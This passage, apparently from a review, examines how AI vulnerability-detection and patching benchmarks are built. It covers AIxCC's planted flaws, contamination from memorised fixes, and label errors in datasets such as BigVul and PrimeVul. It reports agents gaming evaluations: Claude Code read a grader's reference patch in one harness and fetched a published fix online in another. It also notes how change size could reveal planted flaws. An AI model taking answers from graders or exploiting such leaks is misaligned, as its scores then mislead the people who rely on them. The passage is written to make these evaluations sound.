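A benchmark built from real code also needs safe examples, and how researchers choose them can undo much of the benefit of using real code. *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning Based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) introduced Real-Vul, a dataset that covers entire codebases, not just the functions that a fix changed. Detectors with reported scores of up to 99% did worse on it. Searching a whole codebase is closer to what a security auditor does, so Real-Vul looks like a clear improvement in realism.

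When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on a version of Real-Vul with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, it scored 0.967 on held-out data and 0.500 on both parts of BenchVul. They suggest the model had learned to recognise code that looks like it could be vulnerable. Real-Vul's safe examples are ordinary functions from the same projects, many of which presumably do nothing risky. BenchVul's safe examples are repaired versions of the vulnerable functions, which do the same risky things but with the missing check added.

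Both tests are useful. Ordinary safe functions test whether a model can narrow down where to look in a large project, and repaired functions test whether it can tell if the flaw is present. A benchmark whose safe examples are all ordinary functions can't show whether a model can do the second, even if its code is real.

### Flaws written into real projects

Supplying the whole repository gives the model access to the callers. Risse and colleagues note that the existing datasets allow this, since all three record which commit each function came from. They doubt that it would be enough, because detectors that ignore the context already appear to do well. They consider it a stronger option to require a test case that demonstrates the vulnerability. AIxCC supplied whole repositories and required such test cases, and its organisers also wrote most of the flaws themselves.

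DARPA, the US military's research agency, and ARPA-H, its counterpart for health, ran AIxCC from 2023 to 2025 as a competition for teams building autonomous systems that find and repair vulnerabilities. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the August 2025 final, in which seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

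The scored part of the final had 48 challenges based on 24 open-source projects, 14 in C and 10 in Java. The smallest project, libexif, has about 16,000 lines of code, and the largest, Wireshark, has 4.9 million. In 16 challenges the systems had to search the full repository. In the other 32 they received a code change and had to determine whether it introduced a flaw. To prove a finding, a system had to submit a PoC input.

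These challenges contained 63 known vulnerabilities of 34 types. The organisers wrote most of them by hand and modelled them on old, publicly known bugs. A few were real flaws found while the organisers were preparing the challenges. Eight challenges had no planted flaw and served only as places to look for unknown ones.

This design keeps many of Juliet's advantages. The organisers know where the planted flaws are, can choose their types, and have never published a fix for them. The systems also face the difficulties that Juliet lacks, such as finding the relevant code among hundreds of thousands of lines and working out whether an attacker can reach it. The projects may contain other, unknown flaws, but a system that finds one can prove it with an input that triggers it, so the organisers don't have to treat it as a false alarm.

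One disadvantage is that there are only 63 flaws, 23 of them in Java, so a system's success rate on a particular language or weakness type is a rough estimate. Adding more would take a lot of skilled work. The flaws also reflect what the organisers thought was worth testing, and they had to be in code that an automated test program could reach. Five further challenges had no such program, and the organisers left them out of the scoring.

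Planted flaws can also leave traces. Zhang and colleagues report that the code changes with a planted flaw ranged from 163 to 1,407 lines, while those without one ranged from 3,200 to more than a million. A system could have used the size of a change to guess whether it contained a planted flaw and decide where to spend its budget. To score, it still had to submit an input that triggered the flaw or a patch that fixed it. If AIxCC had asked only for yes/no verdicts, a program that counted lines could have got every one right. The projects are also public, so a model that has memorised the original code might detect what the organisers altered.

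The size of real projects also made the scores harder to interpret. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for the runner-up, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to how reliably their systems kept running. Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space for its compiled files, which probably disabled two of the leading systems partway through. Reliability matters to anyone who wants to deploy such a system, but its effect on the scores makes the ranking a fairly weak measure of which team was best at finding vulnerabilities.

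Automation could reduce the work of planting flaws, but according to *Exploring and Improving Real World Vulnerability Data Generation* (2026), earlier tools could insert only simple flaws on a single line and stuck too closely to the examples they started from. BenchVul's synthesised functions suggest that language models may do better, but a self-contained function is much easier to write than a flaw that depends on several files of an existing project. AIxCC's organisers still relied on people for flaws of that kind.

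## How can a benchmark tell reasoning from memory of published fixes?

Developers have usually published the fixes for known flaws in real projects, so a high score on those flaws may reflect memory instead of analysis. The answer can leak in four ways:

- The training set contains a copy of the test function.
- The training set contains code written later than the test function, such as its repaired version.
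- The flaw and its fix are in the model's pretraining data, the huge body of text from which a language model first learns.
- An agent finds the fix during the test, in the repository's history or online.

Duplicated code and training on code written later than the test code are mainly problems for detectors trained on part of the dataset. General-purpose models and agents may have seen the published fixes in pretraining, or may look them up during the test.

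### Copies and later code in the training set

In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared each vulnerable test function in four widely used datasets with the functions in that dataset's training set, ignoring differences in formatting. In CVEfixes, 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions had an exact copy in the training set, compared with 12.7% in BigVul, 3.3% in DiverseVul and 0.6% in Devign. DiverseVul's creators had already removed duplicates, but their method treated copies with different spacing as different functions. These figures are minimums, because a copy with one renamed variable would not count.

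Splitting a dataset at random causes a different problem, which Ding and colleagues call "time travel". The split can put the repaired version of a function in the training set and the older, vulnerable version in the test set. Developers also often fix the same mistake in several functions at once, and a random split can divide those functions between the two sets.

PrimeVul, the dataset that Ding and colleagues built in response, has no exact copies and splits functions by date, with the oldest 80% for training, the next 10% for tuning and the newest 10% for testing. Functions from the same commit stay together. StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 score of 68% when trained and tested on BigVul but only 18% when trained and tested on PrimeVul. Leaks can't explain all of this drop, because PrimeVul also has more accurate labels and a smaller share of vulnerable functions,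 and the smaller share lowers F1 by itself.

Szolnoki and Antal (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *JavaVulBench* by splitting one collection of 30,637 Java methods in several ways. The table shows the F1 scores of two of the detectors they trained.

| Split | UniXcoder | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.446 | 0.341 |
| No project in both training and test sets | 0.298 | 0.062 |
| Trained on CVEs from before 2023, tested on CVEs from July 2023 onwards | 0.171 | 0.335 |

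Both detectors did best on the random split. UniXcoder did much worse on newer flaws, while DeepSeek-Coder did almost as well on them and failed only when the projects were unfamiliar. A chronological split lets a detector train on older code from the projects in the test. That is fair if the detector will scan the same company's code for years, but it overestimates how well the detector will do on new projects.

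Neither kind of split helps if the model saw the fixes during pretraining. *Repairing vulnerabilities without invisible hands* (Camporese and Massacci, 2025) uses PrimeVul as an example. The dataset has been on GitHub since March 2024, and its commits are older still, so a model from 2024 may have seen them even though the PrimeVul paper didn't appear at a conference until May 2025.

### Patches that match the developers' own

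AI companies don't publish the training data of their leading models, so researchers have to infer from a model's output whether it has memorised a fix. In *PATCHBENCH*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for patches that closely resemble the developers' own. They used SEC-bench, a set of 300 repair tasks in C and C++ based on publicly known flaws. In each task, an agent receives the repository, a sanitizer report and a proof of concept (PoC), and passes if the PoC no longer triggers an error. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of the tasks.

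One of Codex's patches shows why a plain text comparison would not work. The developers of OpenEXR, an image library, had repaired a flaw by adding a bounds check that prints an error message. Codex added the same check in the same place, with the same return value, but it worded the message differently, wrote a comment and changed a loop elsewhere. A text comparison would show many differences between the two patches, even though they do the same thing.

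Shen and colleagues therefore designed a similarity measure called DiffBLEU. It adapts CodeBLEU, one of the metrics that VulnLLMEval uses, and is a weighted sum of four scores between 0 and 1:

DiffBLEU = 0.3*T* + 0.3*K* + 0.2*S* + 0.2*D*

- *T* measures how many short sequences of tokens in the agent's patch also occur in the developers' patch.
- *K* is the same, except that keywords of the programming language count for more.
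- *S* is the share of grammatical structures in the code around the agent's change that match the code around the developers' change.
- *D* is the share of matching data-flow links, which record how values pass from one variable to another.

Before comparing tokens, DiffBLEU removes comments, replaces values such as error messages with placeholders, and marks each token as added or deleted, so that adding a line never matches deleting it. For *S* and *D*, it considers only code connected to the change, because large amounts of unchanged code would otherwise make any two patches look alike.

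Shen and colleagues treat a score above 0.75 as a sign of memorisation. The changed tokens contribute at most 0.6 to the score, so a patch can't exceed the threshold unless its surroundings also match at least partly. If the surroundings match perfectly, the patch needs only about 58% of the 0.6 available for changed tokens.

To choose the threshold, the researchers had another model, Kimi K2.6, repair 100 flaws from ARVO, a collection of reproducible C and C++ vulnerabilities. Three security researchers judged whether each patch was substantially similar to the developers' fix. On a second set of 100 flaws, DiffBLEU flagged no patch that the reviewers considered different from the developers' fix, and they considered only 1.1% of the unflagged patches similar.

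The table shows the share of patches on SEC-bench that scored above 0.75. The models working alone received the vulnerable code and its immediate context but could not explore the repository or run anything.

| Model | Alone | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% (Claude Code) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% (OpenHands) |

On average, 11% of patches from models alone and 25% of patches from agents closely resembled the developers' fix. Shen and colleagues suggest that the agents' rate is higher because they collect more of the surrounding code, which helps the model recall what it has memorised.

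### Does similarity prove memory?

DiffBLEU seems good at finding similar patches, but its validation can't show why they are similar, since the reviewers judged only how much the patches had in common. A small bug may have one natural fix. Nearly any competent programmer who repaired the array function from the first section would add `index >= 0`, and DiffBLEU would probably flag all of their patches.

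The difference between agents and models working alone doesn't show whether patches come from reasoning or memory either. Agents can compile and test their patches, so they probably produce more correct ones, and correct patches tend to resemble each other. SEC-bench also makes it easy to find where to edit. In 208 of its 300 tasks, the developers' fix lies in a function on the crash stack, the list of active functions in the sanitizer report. An agent that just follows the report will often edit the same function as the developers.

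Many flaws have more than one workable fix. *MemRepair* (2026), a paper on a repair agent, describes many successful repairs that changed different files from the developers' fix. Developers often repaired a low-level function, while the agent blocked the bad input in one of the function's callers. If a flaw can be fixed in several places, a patch nearly identical to the published one is better evidence of memory. But some of the agent's alternative repairs may stop only the tested input, so these results don't show how many flaws have two equally good fixes.

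The same three agents produced almost no close matches (0.0%, 1.4% and 0.9%) on PatchBench, which Shen and colleagues built from altered versions of old flaws. This suggests that memory was behind the matches on SEC-bench, but PatchBench's tasks are also harder, which would have reduced the similarity even if the agents had memorised nothing. PatchBench includes only flaws whose fix lies off the crash stack, so the right place to make the change is harder to find. About 40% of the patches scored zero because they changed entirely different code from the reference patch.

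Altering the SEC-bench tasks without changing which flaws they cover would have separated the two explanations. So would measuring how often agents match the developers' patches for flaws newer than their training data. Without such a comparison, the 25% figure is a rough indication of how much memorisation might matter. Agents probably arrived at some of the flagged patches independently. Memory may also have helped with patches that DiffBLEU did not flag, for instance if a model remembered where the flaw was but wrote its own fix. Shen and colleagues say they did not aim to identify exactly what the models had memorised.

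### Answers within the agent's reach

Another possible explanation for the matches is that the agents looked up the fix. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* points out that SEC-bench includes each project's full history, which contains the later fix, and lets agents connect to the internet. Shen and colleagues do not mention removing the history for their similarity study. The models working alone had no history to search, which would also fit their lower figures.

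The same paper describes three runs in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found the answer this way. In a task on xz, a compression package, it went online right after reading the bug description and retrieved the developers' fix on its fourth web request. In a task on PHP, the researchers recreated an early version of their harness that gave the agent access to the grader's files. The agent read the reference patch there and made identical changes.

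The third run is harder to judge. The task concerned bluemonday, a package that removes dangerous code from web pages, and the bug description mentioned an earlier, related issue. The agent searched the project's history for that issue, found a commit with the change it needed, and followed it almost line by line. The researchers count this as a leak, although they concede that a human developer would have done the same.

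*FrogNano* (2026), a paper about training a small coding agent, counts reading commits from before the vulnerable version as ordinary debugging, even if the old code resembles the fix. It counts reading later commits as a leak if they concern the same issue and influence the patch. This rule seems better because real maintainers have the older history and a good agent should use it.

Removing only the later commits from a repository takes more work than deleting its whole history, because those commits can survive in several places. SWE-bench, a popular benchmark for general programming, takes several steps to remove them from its Python tasks. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* instead deletes the whole history and starts a new one with a single commit.

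Benchmark builders could block most of these routes with little effort, but few do. Of the 13 benchmarks and datasets in the paper's survey, none blocks internet access at the network level, and six keep the full project history. An agent that can run shell commands can still download the fix even if its search tool is switched off.

### Scores before and after the training cutoff

If memory inflates scores, a model should do worse on flaws published after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. JavaVulBench lets researchers check this by marking each test item, for each model, as "risky" if its CVE came out before the cutoff and "clean" if it came out afterwards.

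The table covers the four models that Szolnoki and Antal consider the strongest of those they tested, none of which is still current. The risky shares are based on the full test set of 12,139 methods, while the F1 scores come from a sample of 200.

| Model | Training cutoff | Risky items | F1, all items | F1, clean items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 12% | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | June 2024 | 32% | 0.296 | 0.323 |
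| DeepSeek-V3 | July 2024 | 44% | 0.302 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | March 2025 | 59% | 0.444 | 0.480 |

Szolnoki and Antal write that all four models did better on the clean items, but their figures show that DeepSeek-V3 did slightly worse. They suggest that the older, risky items are harder. If so, the comparison can't rule out memory, because memory could have raised scores on the risky items and still left them below scores on the clean ones.

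The differences are also too small to mean much. About 80 of the 200 methods should be clean for Claude Sonnet 4, and if the sample resembles the whole dataset, only about 14 of those are vulnerable. The model's gain would disappear if it changed its verdict on a few methods. Some of the 80 may also have leaked into its training data, since developers can publish a fix before the CVE appears.

*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) makes a better-controlled comparison, using an agent that tries to reproduce known Linux kernel flaws without internet access. The paper dates each flaw by its patch and checks that the older and newer groups contain similar kinds of bugs. In one configuration, the agent reproduced 48.3% of the 58 older flaws and 45.2% of the 42 newer ones. In a stronger configuration, it reproduced 58.6% and 52.4%. Both differences are in the direction we would expect if memory helped. But with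 so few flaws, each difference has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so the results are compatible with both no memory effect and a fairly large one.

Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, found no advantage for older flaws either. They tested eight models on Linux kernel code, and accuracy averaged 44.3% on flaws from before 2025 and 44.7% on flaws from 2025. The models were mostly small and did no better than guessing on either group. Whatever they had memorised evidently did not improve their accuracy, but larger models may be different.

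Zibaeirad and Vieira also trained three models on existing vulnerability datasets and found no consistent benefit when a test item's CVE number had appeared in the training data. They attribute this to datasets often attaching a CVE number to every function that the fixing commit touched, so a shared number doesn't mean the model has seen the vulnerable function. This is a good reason not to measure contamination by counting shared CVE numbers. Their estimate that 84% of the overlapping samples give a model nothing useful to remember is less convincing, because the two faults behind it affect at most 137 of the 281 samples, or 49%.

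These studies don't show a large memory effect, but they can't rule out a moderate one, and they mostly test tasks other than writing patches. A model that has partly memorized a fix might well reproduce it when asked for a patch and still fail to tell whether a given function is from before or after the fix.

Future comparisons could control for difficulty by including an older model for which all the flaws are new. If a newer model's lead over the older one is much bigger on flaws from before the newer model's cutoff than on later ones, memory is a likely reason.

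Some researchers test for memory directly. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) gave three models only the names of test cases from the OWASP Benchmark and asked which cases were vulnerable. All three were right about half the time, as they would be by guessing. This rules out a memorised list of answers, but the models might still recognise the code itself.

*RealVuln* (2026) includes 120 pieces of safe code that a scanner might wrongly flag. Remembering only that a file had a vulnerability doesn't help a model with these, but remembering the exact fix might.

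### What the remedies cost and leave open

| Remedy | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws newer than the training cutoff | Constant collection and labelling | Few items, which soon become too old |
| Old flaws in altered code | Engineering and manual review | Memory of the idea behind the fix |
| Misleading location hints | Extra test runs | Whether the model recalled the fix or saw through the hint |
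| Private test set | Secure hosting, no outside review | Memory of flaws that are public anyway |
| Stable core with a refreshed part | Permanent maintenance | Differences in difficulty between the parts |

*SecureMind* (Wang, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for new flaws. A user enters the model's training cutoff, and the framework collects later examples from six public sources, including GitHub's security advisories and the National Vulnerability Database. It retrieves the vulnerable function and its repaired version, and a language model filters out flaws unrelated to memory errors. Adding new items therefore takes little work, but nobody checks each label. Models with different cutoffs may also get different test items, so their scores may not be directly comparable.

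There may also be few new flaws to use. Only 21 of the 500 tasks in *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) come from advisories published in 2026. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) had 16 combinations of agent, model and task in which the flaw was newer than the model's cutoff, but they involved only three CVEs. The researchers did not compare success rates before and after the cutoff because the result would have depended mostly on how hard those three were. They also could not classify the tasks for Kimi K2.5 because its developer had not published a cutoff.

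PatchBench gets more items by reusing old flaws. Shen and colleagues reverse the developers' fix and search for the newest version of the project in which the reversed change still works. The project must compile, the PoC must trigger the same error, and the original fix must still remove it. They then rename variables, rewrite loops, reorder code and make other changes that preserve behaviour, so that the old patch no longer fits. Finally, they repair any alterations that broke the code and write a reference patch by hand. This produces 213 tasks from 32 projects, compared with the 40 C flaws that experts wrote for AIxCC.

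This prevents an agent from copying the old patch word for word, but a model that remembers which check was missing can still add it under the new variable names. A model may also have memorised the newer, correct version of the project and notice how the test code differs from it. PatchBench is now public, so future models may train on it, although Shen and colleagues can use the same method to produce new tasks.

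Changing the code also tests something other than memory. SecureMind can alter its samples in 14 ways, some harmless, such as adding comments, and some deliberately deceptive, such as giving a dangerous function a safe-sounding name. Wang and colleagues found that small changes can make models miss vulnerabilities or raise false alarms. The models may have memorised the original code, or they may rely too much on names. To isolate memory, researchers should apply the same changes to flaws the model can't have seen and check whether its score falls less.

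Camporese and Massacci propose a test that takes less work. They plan to tell models that the flaw is a few lines from its real location. A model that reasons from the hint should do worse as the hint moves further from the flaw, while one that reproduces a memorised fix should be unaffected. In their example, the line marked as vulnerable in a short Java function contained only a curly bracket, and GPT-3.5 still produced the developers' fix.

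Their paper describes the design and contains no results beyond such examples. *PATCHEVAL* (2025) has the closest available data. Its three best models repaired an average of 46.3 vulnerabilities without line hints, 54.3 with precise hints and 42.7 with imprecise ones. The hints clearly affected the repairs, so the models weren't just reproducing memorized fixes, but most of the repairs did not depend on the hints.

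The proposed test is weak because a good model can ignore a bad hint without remembering the published fix. If the hint points to a curly bracket, the model can recognize that a bracket is not a vulnerability, read the rest of a ten-line function, and find the real flaw. As models improve, ignoring a bad hint therefore becomes weaker evidence of memory. Camporese and Massacci partly address this by including transformed versions of the code, for which no published fix exists.

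A private test set prevents AI companies from training on the benchmark's files. It doesn't help much if the flaws come from public CVE records, since models can learn the fixes from the original projects. The flaws therefore need to be unpublished or newly written, like those in AIxCC. Keeping the test set private also makes mistakes in the benchmark harder to find. Ding and Wu could identify the faulty CyberGym tasks only because they had access to the descriptions, patches and crash reports.

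A benchmark can also combine a stable core with a part that the maintainers replace regularly. The core lets researchers compare models over several years, and the refreshed part shows how they do on flaws they can't have memorised. *RealVuln* is moving in this direction, with plans to add repositories published after the models' training cutoffs. The maintainers should report the two scores separately, because an average would hide the difference that indicates memory. They would also need to rerun a few older models after each refresh to check whether the new flaws are simply harder.

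## Who should decide which code is vulnerable: experts, non-experts or software?

A benchmark's builders need to record which code is vulnerable. They usually infer this from the commits that fixed the vulnerabilities, but those commits often also change code that had nothing wrong with it. For example, the commit that fixed CVE-2019-11922 in zstd, Facebook's compression library, changed four functions. It added a check to one of them to prevent a write past the end of a buffer, and only added debugging messages to the other three. The BigVul dataset labels all four as vulnerable, so a model that correctly classifies the other three as safe is marked wrong on all three.

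*VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes this case as part of an audit of 35,849 labels. Earlier audits had already shown that such errors are common, though they covered at most 100 functions per dataset.

### Why labels go wrong

According to Ding and colleagues, researchers build most large datasets by collecting commits that fix vulnerabilities and labeling the old version of every changed function as vulnerable. They label the new versions, and the functions that the commit did not change, as not vulnerable.

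The "vulnerable" labels go wrong for three main reasons, which Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, identified and Risse and colleagues later confirmed:

- The commit doesn't fix a vulnerability. The makers of D2A, for example, searched commit messages for security-related words, but a message that contains the word "memory" may have nothing to do with unsafe memory use.
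- The function changed only to support the fix. If developers repair a buffer overflow by giving a function an extra size parameter, they also have to edit every function that calls it.
- The change has nothing to do with the fix, such as a new comment or different spacing.

Risse and colleagues counted these causes in their samples of 100 "vulnerable" functions per dataset.

| Dataset | Commit not a security fix | Supporting change | Unrelated change | Total wrong |
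|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 13 | 29 | 19 | 61 |
| Devign | 27 | 19 | 4 | 50 |
| DiverseVul | 1 | 23 | 11 | 35 |

The "not vulnerable" labels mean only that nobody had reported a flaw in the code when the researchers collected it. Croft and colleagues found identical functions in BigVul with opposite labels. A function was labelled "not vulnerable" when one commit left it unchanged, then "vulnerable" after developers discovered a flaw in it. Zhang and Chen found that 10.5% of the distinct functions labelled "vulnerable" in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul are also labelled "not vulnerable" somewhere in the three datasets. Some of these conflicts may come from wrong "vulnerable" labels instead.

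Nobody knows how many "not vulnerable" labels are wrong. Croft and colleagues left them out of their accuracy check because no method can reliably show that code has no flaws. The other audits described here also start from functions labelled vulnerable, so their error rates apply only to "vulnerable" labels.

### The case for software and the case for experts

Zibaeirad and Vieira label the code in VulnLLMEval with a script, for scale and consistency. Their method avoids the mistake in the zstd example because it joins everything a commit changed into one block. The zstd commit would produce a single block, correctly labelled vulnerable.

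Of the 100 BigVul functions counted above, only 39 were vulnerable, but 87 came from a commit that fixed a vulnerability. A benchmark that labels whole commits can therefore be much more accurate than one that applies the commit's label to each function. However, a correct verdict on a whole commit doesn't show that the model can identify the vulnerable function.

*VADER* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relies on experts to decide which code is vulnerable. Security specialists searched open-source projects for flaws and wrote a report on each one, with its CWE number, cause, severity, a patch and a way to test the patch. One of five security engineers, each with at least six years of experience, then reviewed the report. The reviewer checked that the flaw was real, that the patch removed its cause, and that the test showed the flaw before the patch but not after. Reports that failed had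 to be revised or were left out. The benchmark contains 174 cases in 15 programming languages.

This process avoids the errors that come from relying on fixing commits, and it gives each label an explanation that others can check. However, Liu and colleagues don't report how many submissions the reviewers rejected or how often the two experts disagreed. The reviewers also read the submitter's explanation before judging the case, which may have made them more likely to accept it.

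Some of the accepted cases are debatable. Twelve have the lowest severity rating, which in VADER means that nobody can currently exploit the weakness. The example in the benchmark's prompt is a Python function that asks for a book code and calls itself if the code is invalid. After roughly a thousand wrong entries in a row, Python stops the program with an error. This is a bug, but a person who can type into the program could usually close it anyway, so it's hard to see what an attacker would gain.

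### What the audits found

The table shows the share of "vulnerable" labels that each audit team judged correct. The column headings give the number of functions each team checked per dataset.

| Dataset | Croft and colleagues (70) | Ding and colleagues (50) | Risse and colleagues (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet | 100% | – | – |
| D2A | 29% | – | – |
| BigVul | 54% | 25% | 39% |
| Devign | 80% | 24% | 47% |
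| DiverseVul | – | 60% | 65% |
| SVEN | – | 94% | – |
| PrimeVul, OneFunc rule | – | 86% | – |
| PrimeVul, NVDCheck rule | – | 92% | – |

Croft and colleagues report that 20% to 71% of labels in the three real-world datasets are inaccurate, which corresponds to the 80% to 29% accurate labels in the table. Ding and colleagues took their figures for BigVul and DiverseVul from an earlier audit by DiverseVul's creators.

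Human labelling evidently doesn't guarantee accurate labels. People labelled both SVEN and Devign, but Ding and colleagues found SVEN's labels the most accurate of the datasets they compared and Devign's the least. For SVEN, people checked individual functions. Devign's annotators decided only whether a commit was related to security, and every function in a security-related commit was then labelled vulnerable. Ding and colleagues also found that many of these commits didn't fix a vulnerability, so the annotators made mistakes even on this easier question.

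SVEN's accuracy limited its size, and it has only 803 vulnerable functions and nine types of weakness. PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable functions and 140 types, and uses two automatic labeling rules that are nearly as accurate. OneFunc labels a function vulnerable only if it is the only one that the fixing commit changed. NVDCheck uses the description in the National Vulnerability Database, for instance by looking for the name of the vulnerable function. Neither rule would label the three harmless zstd functions as vulnerable unless the description named one of them.

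PrimeVul still relies on experts, because NVDCheck depends on descriptions that people with security knowledge wrote. Its rules also work by leaving out difficult cases. A flaw whose repair needed changes in five functions fails the OneFunc test and enters the dataset only if its description is specific enough. PrimeVul's labels are more accurate partly because its flaws have simpler fixes, so a model's score may be a poor guide to how it handles flaws with more complicated fixes.

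Other automatic methods can produce very different datasets from the same project. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One Strategy Does Not Fit All*, used three methods to find fixing commits in OpenSSL. A search for security-related phrases found 1,086 commits. A stricter method and one based on a language model each found far fewer. Those two methods had only 16 commits in common, although both used the same information. A benchmark's users therefore learn very little about the quality of its labels from knowing that they are automatic.

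### Why experts disagree

The three audits disagree most about Devign, with estimates of 80%, 47% and 24%. These gaps are too large to be explained by the margin of error, which is roughly ten points for samples of 50 to 100 functions. The auditors were all researchers with security experience, and all read the fixing commits. They differed mainly in what they counted as a correct label.

Croft and colleagues asked whether the changed code was relevant to the reported flaw, and accepted the label if they weren't sure. Risse and colleagues asked whether the function was the source of the vulnerability. If a check could go in either a function or its caller, they counted only the function as vulnerable. Ding and colleagues were stricter still and rejected functions if the vulnerability was spread across several of them.

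Croft and colleagues write that they checked only the "vulnerable" labels. This rules out another explanation offered by Risse and colleagues, that Croft and colleagues also audited functions labelled safe.

A bigger factor is which commits the teams accepted as security fixes. Croft and colleagues rejected about 7% of the Devign functions because the commit didn't fix a vulnerability, while Risse and colleagues rejected 27% for that reason. This gap accounts for more than half of the difference between their estimates. Devign records a commit for each function but no CVE number, so auditors often have to decide whether an ordinary-looking bug fix had security consequences.

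Researchers often measure this kind of disagreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave the same number of "vulnerable" answers but distributed them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

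Zhang and Chen calculated kappa for the 70 BigVul functions that both Croft's and Risse's teams had checked. The teams agreed on 77.1% of them and would have agreed on 48.9% by chance, so kappa is (0.771 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489) = 0.55. Researchers conventionally call this moderate agreement.

The teams disagreed mostly in one direction. Croft and colleagues accepted 38 of the 70 labels, and the chance agreement of 48.9% implies that Risse and colleagues accepted 26. Because the teams agreed on 54 functions, Croft's team must have accepted 14 that Risse's team rejected, and rejected only 2 that Risse's team accepted. Careless mistakes would probably have gone both ways about equally often, so Risse's team using a stricter definition of "vulnerable" would explain the pattern better.

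A high kappa doesn't show that the labels are correct, because two raters can make the same mistake. For *LLMVul* (2026), a dataset of C and C++ functions written by language models, two people checked 100 functions and reached a kappa of 0.79. Risse and colleagues reached only 0.64 before they discussed their disagreements. But the raters for *LLMVul* saw only the function and a CWE number, while Risse and colleagues also read the fixing commit and any CVE report. They could not confirm a single vulnerability in their sample from the function alone. Raters who see as little as those for *LLMVul* did may agree because they all look for the same suspicious calls.

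A benchmark paper should therefore report the question raters were asked and the evidence they used, as well as the kappa. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a label means that a function caused the vulnerability or was only related to the fix.

### Checking labels by running the code

Reading code leaves room for these disagreements. Zhang and Chen wanted evidence that other researchers could reproduce, so they had AI agents try to trigger each labelled flaw. They used Claude Opus 5.0 in the Claude Code harness and checked every function labelled vulnerable in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. For each function, the agent goes through six stages:

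1. It reconstructs the project as it was just before and just after the fix.
2. It reads the fix and the surrounding code, forms a hypothesis about the flaw, and chooses a way to observe it, such as a sanitizer.
3. It writes an input, runs it on the old version, and uses the result to improve the next attempt.
4. It runs the same input on both versions and checks whether the labelled function causes the fault.
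5. It saves the code, inputs and logs, and repeats the experiment in a clean environment.
6. It assigns an outcome according to fixed rules.

If the agent can't build and run the whole project, it may extract the function and write a small program to call it. It has to keep the checks and conditions that apply in the real project, or it could introduce a flaw that the project doesn't have.

In the agent's first attempt at the zstd example, the sanitizer reported a bad write in the agent's own test program, not in zstd. The agent then searched for an output buffer size that would trigger the overflow, using 19 compression levels and 40 kinds of input. On its third attempt, it made the old version of zstd write one byte past the end of a 192-byte buffer. The fixed version returned an error instead. The agent also ran the changed lines in the other three functions without causing a fault, and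 corrected those functions' labels.

The experiment also showed that the CVE record gives the wrong weakness type. The record describes the flaw as a race condition, in which the result depends on the timing of simultaneous operations, but the agent found a missing size check. If a benchmark item took its answer key from the record, a model that gave the correct type would have failed it.

The table shows the outcomes after human review.

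| Outcome | BigVul | PrimeVul | DiverseVul | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 40.5% | 92.2% | 55.7% | 57.2% |
| Corrected to "not vulnerable" | 43.4% | 1.4% | 10.6% | 19.0% |
| Undecided | 13.6% | 6.2% | 32.3% | 22.3% |
| No usable test | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Number of labels | 10,900 | 6,004 | 18,945 | 35,849 |

The results for PrimeVul closely match the 86% and 92% that Ding and colleagues found by reading the code. Two very different methods therefore support PrimeVul's strict rules and reveal serious problems in BigVul.

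A labelled function counts as "confirmed" if the agent observed a real defect and traced it to that function, even if the defect isn't the one in the CVE and the agent hasn't shown that an attacker could reach it. Some confirmed functions may therefore contain only ordinary bugs under the definition of a vulnerability used here.

This partly explains why the agent disagreed with human auditors. The agent and Risse and colleagues both reached a verdict on 92 BigVul functions and agreed on 71 of them (kappa 0.55). In 17 of the 21 disagreements, the agent confirmed a function as vulnerable that the humans considered secure. The humans had blamed a different function in seven of these cases, and had decided that the commit wasn't a security fix in the other ten. The agent agreed less with Croft and colleagues (kappa 0.36).

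Zhang and Chen also reviewed 581 randomly chosen decisions themselves without knowing what the agent had decided. They supported 90% to 92% of the confirmations, depending on the dataset, and 93% to 99% of the corrections. These rates may be somewhat too high, because the reviewers had helped write the rules and worked from inputs and logs that the agent had collected, so they could have missed the same things it did. The agent also made each decision only once, so it is unknown how often its decisions would differ if it repeated them.

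Even so, the method is cheap enough to use on whole datasets. It took about 20 minutes per function and cost $60,000 in total, or less than $2 per label. Risse and colleagues spent more than 150 hours on 300 functions, or over half an hour each. At that speed and the $30 an hour that VADER paid its annotators, checking all 35,849 labels would cost over $500,000.

The corrections also lowered scores substantially. When Zhang and Chen tested five detectors trained on BigVul's original labels against the corrected labels, all five got lower F1 scores. For the detector LineVul, 76% of alarms were correct when the researchers left out the relabelled functions, but only 47% when they included those functions as safe code. LineVul had apparently learned to flag many functions that were just part of a fixing commit. The original labels counted these alarms as correct, which made the detector look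 much better than it was.

### Why a failed attack doesn't prove safety

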